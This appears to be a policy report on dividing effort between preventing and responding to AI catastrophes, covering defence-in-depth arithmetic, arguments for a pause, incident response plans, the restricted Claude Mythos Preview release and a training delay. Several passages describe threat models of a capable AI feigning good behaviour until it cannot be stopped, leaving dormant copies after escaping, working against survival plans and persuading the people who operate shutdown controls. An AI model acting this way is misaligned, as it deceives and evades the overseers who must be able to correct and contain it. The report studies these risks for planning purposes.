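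Shah's third point is still the most important difference, since companies choose whether to train each new model. But the leading developers have continued to build more capable systems. Governments also had the option to prevent pandemics at their source before 2020, and they spent little on it. So the point helps to show that prevention is possible (the premise about means), but it gives much weaker support to the premise about politics.

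Krakovna later noted that Britain delayed its response to the Alpha variant in late 2020, partly because ministers didn't want to cancel Christmas, although they knew by then that early lockdowns work better. Governments generally reacted faster to Omicron a year later. Krakovna took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones, and thought smaller AI disasters might teach them in the same way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes a similar improvement. By the time of the Delta variant in 2021, after two waves and several lockdowns, all four British governments had learned to delay reopening while more people got vaccinated.

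## Dividing effort between prevention and response

Even a government that learns from practice has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe and how much on coping with one. That depends largely on whether measures that would lower the chance of catastrophe exist now. People who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about this. Some think only a halt to development would work, while others expect a halt to fail and would rather make society harder to damage.

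### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. Something goes wrong, it grows into a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe then kills everyone or stops the survivors from recovering. Prevention can block the path at the start, response while the damage is growing, and resilience at the end, so humanity dies out only if all three fail. (Their response layer includes preparedness, and by resilience they mean only humanity's capacity to survive a global catastrophe.)

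The chance of extinction, p, is then:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 20%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of the three halves the chance of extinction to 0.5%.

Comparing cuts in percentage points can therefore be misleading. Cutting g from 50% to 40% lowers the total only to 0.8%, while cutting e from 20% to 10%, also a ten-point cut, lowers it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which probability people can halve the most times with the money they have.

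Suppose the first halving of each probability costs $1 billion, and each further halving of the same probability costs twice as much as the one before. A government that spends $3 billion on prevention alone gets two halvings, which leaves a risk of 0.25%. If it spends $1 billion on each of the three layers, it gets three halvings and a risk of 0.125%. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually favour funding all three layers, provided the budget is more than enough to pay for the cheapest improvements in any one of them.

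They make an exception for a layer that is almost certain to fail. Once a large asteroid has struck, people can do little to keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

The formula also leaves out catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Halving c would halve the chance of these too, but halving e would not prevent any of them. A government that also wants to avoid disasters that kill millions therefore has a reason to spend more on prevention than the formula implies.

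### When one event defeats several layers

In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb had several safety devices, but the break-up got past most of them by setting off several steps in the arming sequence, much as a deliberate release would have. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes an engineer who later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

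The multiplication above is still correct in such cases, as long as g and e are the chances of failure in the situation that has arisen. People go wrong when they estimate g and e from ordinary accidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers, and these could be important for AI. They class an AI system that kills people to stop them interfering as an "agency risk", because it could anticipate survival plans and work against them, which an asteroid can't do.

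The table shows the effect for two kinds of catastrophe. Ordinary ones behave as in the example above, while in the other kind response and resilience fail together.

| Share of catastrophes that defeat both later layers | Chance of extinction | If response to ordinary catastrophes fails half as often | If catastrophes of every kind are half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
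| **One in ten** | 1.9% | 1.45% | 0.95% |
| **Half** | 5.5% | 5.25% | 2.75% |
| **Nine in ten** | 9.1% | 9.05% | 4.55% |

A one-in-ten share nearly doubles the risk, and a better response then removes less than a quarter of it. At nine in ten, a better response barely reduces the risk. Prevention halves the risk in every row, but only if it works on the most capable systems as well as on ordinary ones. In the second row, a safety test that halved only the ordinary catastrophes would leave a risk of 1.45%, no better than improving the response. Much of the disagreement about a pause is about which row applies.

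One event can also weaken the defences needed against a later one. In 1977 a bomb at another airport forced flights to divert to Tenerife, where the airport became so congested that planes had to taxi along the runway. Two airliners collided there in the worst accident in aviation history. Similarly, a long run of AI-assisted cyberattacks might exhaust the security teams that a government would need if an AI system escaped.

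### The case that only a pause would work

If an AI system were much more capable than people, it would presumably expect them to resist it, so it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it. People would then see no small, early problem to respond to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and call for an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence and supervise large computing clusters. Irving also wants a pause, mainly because he expects that a decision will be needed before the scientific disputes are settled.

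If this is right, g and e are both close to 100%. As with asteroids, spending on the response would be futile, and prevention should get nearly all the money. A pause also has an advantage over other preventive measures, because a system that nobody trains can't escape, whereas safeguards depend on research that may not succeed. The dispute about a pause is therefore less about whether it would work if everyone observed it than about whether they would (the premise on politics) and what it would cost (the premise on price).

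Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes what a response would involve and, perhaps unintentionally, gives pause advocates some support. It separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible", and offers no response plan for the impossible ones.

In severe cases, responders would cut the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. They would then have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, because the system might have left dormant copies on other devices. In the most severe cases, even a successful response could be catastrophic, because responders might have to shut down power grids, which could disrupt supply chains and threaten the lives of people who depend on medical equipment.

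Gruetzemacher nevertheless concludes that people should invest in resilience, which seems more politically achievable than a pause. Engineers could turn some impossible cases into costly ones by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no system can get around. For example, power stations could have shutdown controls that only people can operate, and autonomous machines could require a cryptographic key before they act. Such measures are mostly preparedness in the sense used here. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could constrain a superhuman system. But an AI system might still persuade the person operating the controls, and nobody has tested such a scheme against a system more capable than its designers.

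The argument for a pause depends heavily on the first dangerous system being far more capable than anyone who might stop it. If systems first become dangerous while people can still contain them, as they contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a response would save lives and might build political support for a later pause. Pause advocates can answer that this period may be short and people may not notice when it ends.

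### The case for adapting instead

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think people can keep control of AI with fairly familiar methods, such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, and they want policy to focus on resilience.

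Critics of restricting AI development doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the combined chance is about 5%. With fifty developers, it is about 39%. A government might be able to supervise five developers, but supervising fifty in many countries could require intrusive monitoring of computers everywhere. Restrictions also make society dependent on a few companies, so a fault at one affects more people. They also leave fewer outsiders able to study the models and build defences.

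Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a developer often can't tell harmful uses from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster. An email provider can check the sender and the links, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Defences close to the harm work well against fraud, but they are less reassuring when a single failure could kill millions.

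Better computer security and disease surveillance would be useful whether AI became superhuman or stayed fairly ordinary, and they would also help against attackers who don't use AI. A long pause in AI development is justified only if the danger is real and fairly near. This difference is a strong argument for cheap forms of resilience, but a measure that helps in more scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent the most harm. If one scenario accounts for nearly all the expected harm, halving the harm in that scenario is better than reducing it by a tenth in every scenario.

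In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues start from the same fall in costs but reach a milder conclusion. They want society to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy the damage. For AI-assisted fraud, this might mean prosecuting the sellers of fraud tools, having banks delay suspicious payments, and compensating victims. The first two are prevention as this report uses the term, though they act further from the developer. Bernardi and colleagues still see a use for limits on developers, because they give society time to adapt.

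Falling costs can also be a reason to pause early, while only a few companies can train the most capable models, because AI may become harder to control as developers multiply. Supporters and opponents of a pause can agree that costs are falling but disagree about whether chip controls would last long enough to be useful.

### The case for both

Preventive measures with a 1% chance of failing each year have about an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 years. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention dominates the expected-value calculations for existential risk. But most work on AI safety already concerns prevention, so additional effort may achieve more if it goes into coordinating a response. This argument from diminishing returns is persuasive as long as response has a reasonable chance of working.

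*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats prevention and resilience as complementary, and points out that people have to build the capacity to recover from a crisis before it happens.

Preparations may affect how much risk leaders are willing to take. A government with an impressive emergency plan might allow riskier AI development. But Gruetzemacher expects leaders to order an emergency shutdown more readily if they know that food and medicine will still reach people. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

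### Planning for an AI emergency

Several proposals for AI emergencies borrow from pandemic planning. Each could fail in a way that people could detect before a catastrophe if they looked for it.

| Preparation | What it borrows | How it could fail | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability-based planning** | Building abilities that work against many viruses | Agencies have the abilities on paper only | In an unannounced drill, nobody has the staff or legal power to act |
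| **Registry of response plans** | International rules on reporting outbreaks | Companies file vague plans, or plans that conflict | Two plans rely on the same people, or a company ignores its own trigger |
| **Incident reporting laws** | Notifiable diseases, which doctors must report | Companies define incidents narrowly, or officials can't use the reports | Victims or journalists reveal incidents that no company reported |
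| **Exercises** | Pandemic simulations | Nobody acts on the lessons | The next exercise finds the same weakness |
| **Triggers** | Case counts that set off restrictions | Too many false alarms, or a measure that misses the danger | People ignore alarms, or harm occurs without one |

**Capability-based planning.** Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in any AI crisis. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They check each capability against a range of scenarios, chosen for variety rather than likelihood, asking whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. Variety matters because a narrow set of scenarios can skew the results, as happened with an earlier American planning list for which 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

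The August 2026 pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so its results are illustrative. The raters judged that all but one of the 13 would need work beforehand. Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of them at once, with no substitutes, while biological scenarios required few. If each of 12 necessary capabilities worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. The pilot was meant to improve the response, but it also gives advocates of a pause a reason to doubt that a response would work.

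Coordination ranked high under most of the priorities the researchers tried, and a government can start on it at little expense by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, containing deployed systems came first and mobilising institutions fell close to zero. A government could therefore do the easy and popular work without much improving its chances in the worst cases.

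Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would write a set of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and overlaps. Organisations might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

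The proposal draws on the reporting deadlines in the International Health Regulations, which help governments learn of a danger at the same time. It also has some experimental support. In games where players must pool enough money to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when players don't know how much is enough, even if they want to cooperate. Seeing each other's plans might help, although Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague commitments leave them freer to bargain with regulators and keep up with competitors.

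California's law on reporting AI incidents has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That may be fast enough to learn from an accident, but 15 days would be far too slow to contain a system that was spreading.

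Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws assume that some official can work out what caused an incident, contain it and fix it. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, since it might mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through a scenario in which an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold until people can no longer control the system. Some employees are worried, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A drill can reveal this sort of gap cheaply. The paper recommends hotlines with trained staff, inspectors inside AI companies, an emergency unit and regular drills. Britain's influenza exercise showed that drills help only if someone then fixes the problems they reveal.

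A trigger for action can save time by settling beforehand who will act and how, but it has to depend on how dangerous the threat is. In 2009 WHO declared swine flu a pandemic because of how far it had spread, although the disease was mostly mild, and the declaration activated some governments' vaccine contracts.

Suppose one new AI model in 50 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also goes off for 5% of the safe ones. About 73% of alarms would then be false. If each alarm shut down a company, people would soon ignore or abolish the system. It would be better for each alarm to start a quick outside investigation, and to require stronger evidence for a shutdown.

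AI companies already have triggers, usually test results that require extra safeguards. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the thresholds differ between companies, and outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Their own method covers what a government should have ready but doesn't set triggers for using it, which they admit is a limitation.

### What restricting Claude Mythos Preview achieved

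In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, explained that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other companies would soon develop equally capable models.

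Finding the flaws was easier than fixing them. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often rely on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

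By November the gap was much larger. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed to them. The security company VulnCheck used a stricter count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and arrived at 217.

| Open-source software, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| **Flaws found, mostly not yet checked by people** | 37,966 |
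| **Flaws disclosed to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Flaws fixed, on Anthropic's count** | 629 |
| **Flaws fixed, on VulnCheck's count** | 217 |
| **Publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic** | 442 |
| **Of those 442, flaws that attackers exploited** | 2 (0.45%) |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why the two counts of fixes differ. The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 are those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

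By Anthropic's count, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month in the seven months after the launch. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. This estimate is rough because many of the reports were recent and some don't describe real flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones.

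The checking required human reviewers, and there were too few. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moved some of the checking to volunteers.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, takes the low rate of exploitation as a sign that the danger was overstated, but someone else could cite the same figure as proof that restricting the model worked. It is weak evidence for either view because the count of 442 leaves out most of the flaws the model found, attackers may exploit some of the 442 later, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

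The restriction gave defenders a little time. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. During those nine weeks, defenders could work only as fast as people could check reports and write fixes. Paying more people to do this work before the launch would probably have made the nine weeks far more valuable, so prevention and preparedness were complements here.

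Software maintainers will soon have less time to fix each flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the deadlines for serious flaws will get shorter in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Secrecy protects people only while attackers don't know about a flaw, and that period is shrinking.

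### What a six-week training delay bought

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

The AI Futures Project estimated in its reply, *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each day gained for the world would therefore require two to three weeks of delay at Anthropic. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and can't be checked directly, but a small figure is plausible because other companies can keep training, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it may make up some of the lost time in January.

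This is a serious problem for anyone who measures a pause's benefit by its length. A pause by all the leading developers would presumably postpone the danger by much more than a pause by one company, which is why most pause advocates want an agreement between governments.

The delay could still be worthwhile, because the two to three days measure only how long it postpones the danger. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to make the next model harder to steal or less likely to deceive its users, that benefit will remain even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the original date. Outsiders will need to know what the staff completed to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. Under the models of learning by waiting, the restart would also depend on those results, whereas Anthropic chose the restart month beforehand.

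### A checklist for judging a proposal

These questions apply equally to a pause, a law and an emergency plan:

1. Which catastrophe does the proposal address, and does it act before or after the harm begins?
2. What evidence is there that it would work on systems as capable as the ones people fear?
3. How far would it have to lower the chance of catastrophe to be worth its cost?
4. Could the event that defeats it also defeat the other defences?
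5. If it buys time, by how much does it postpone the danger, and what is the slowest step in the work people will do meanwhile?
6. What happens if rival companies or countries don't take part?
7. Who has the legal power and the staff to carry it out, and have they practised?
8. What would show within a year that it was failing, and who would then have to change it?
9. Can people undo it if the danger turns out to be small?
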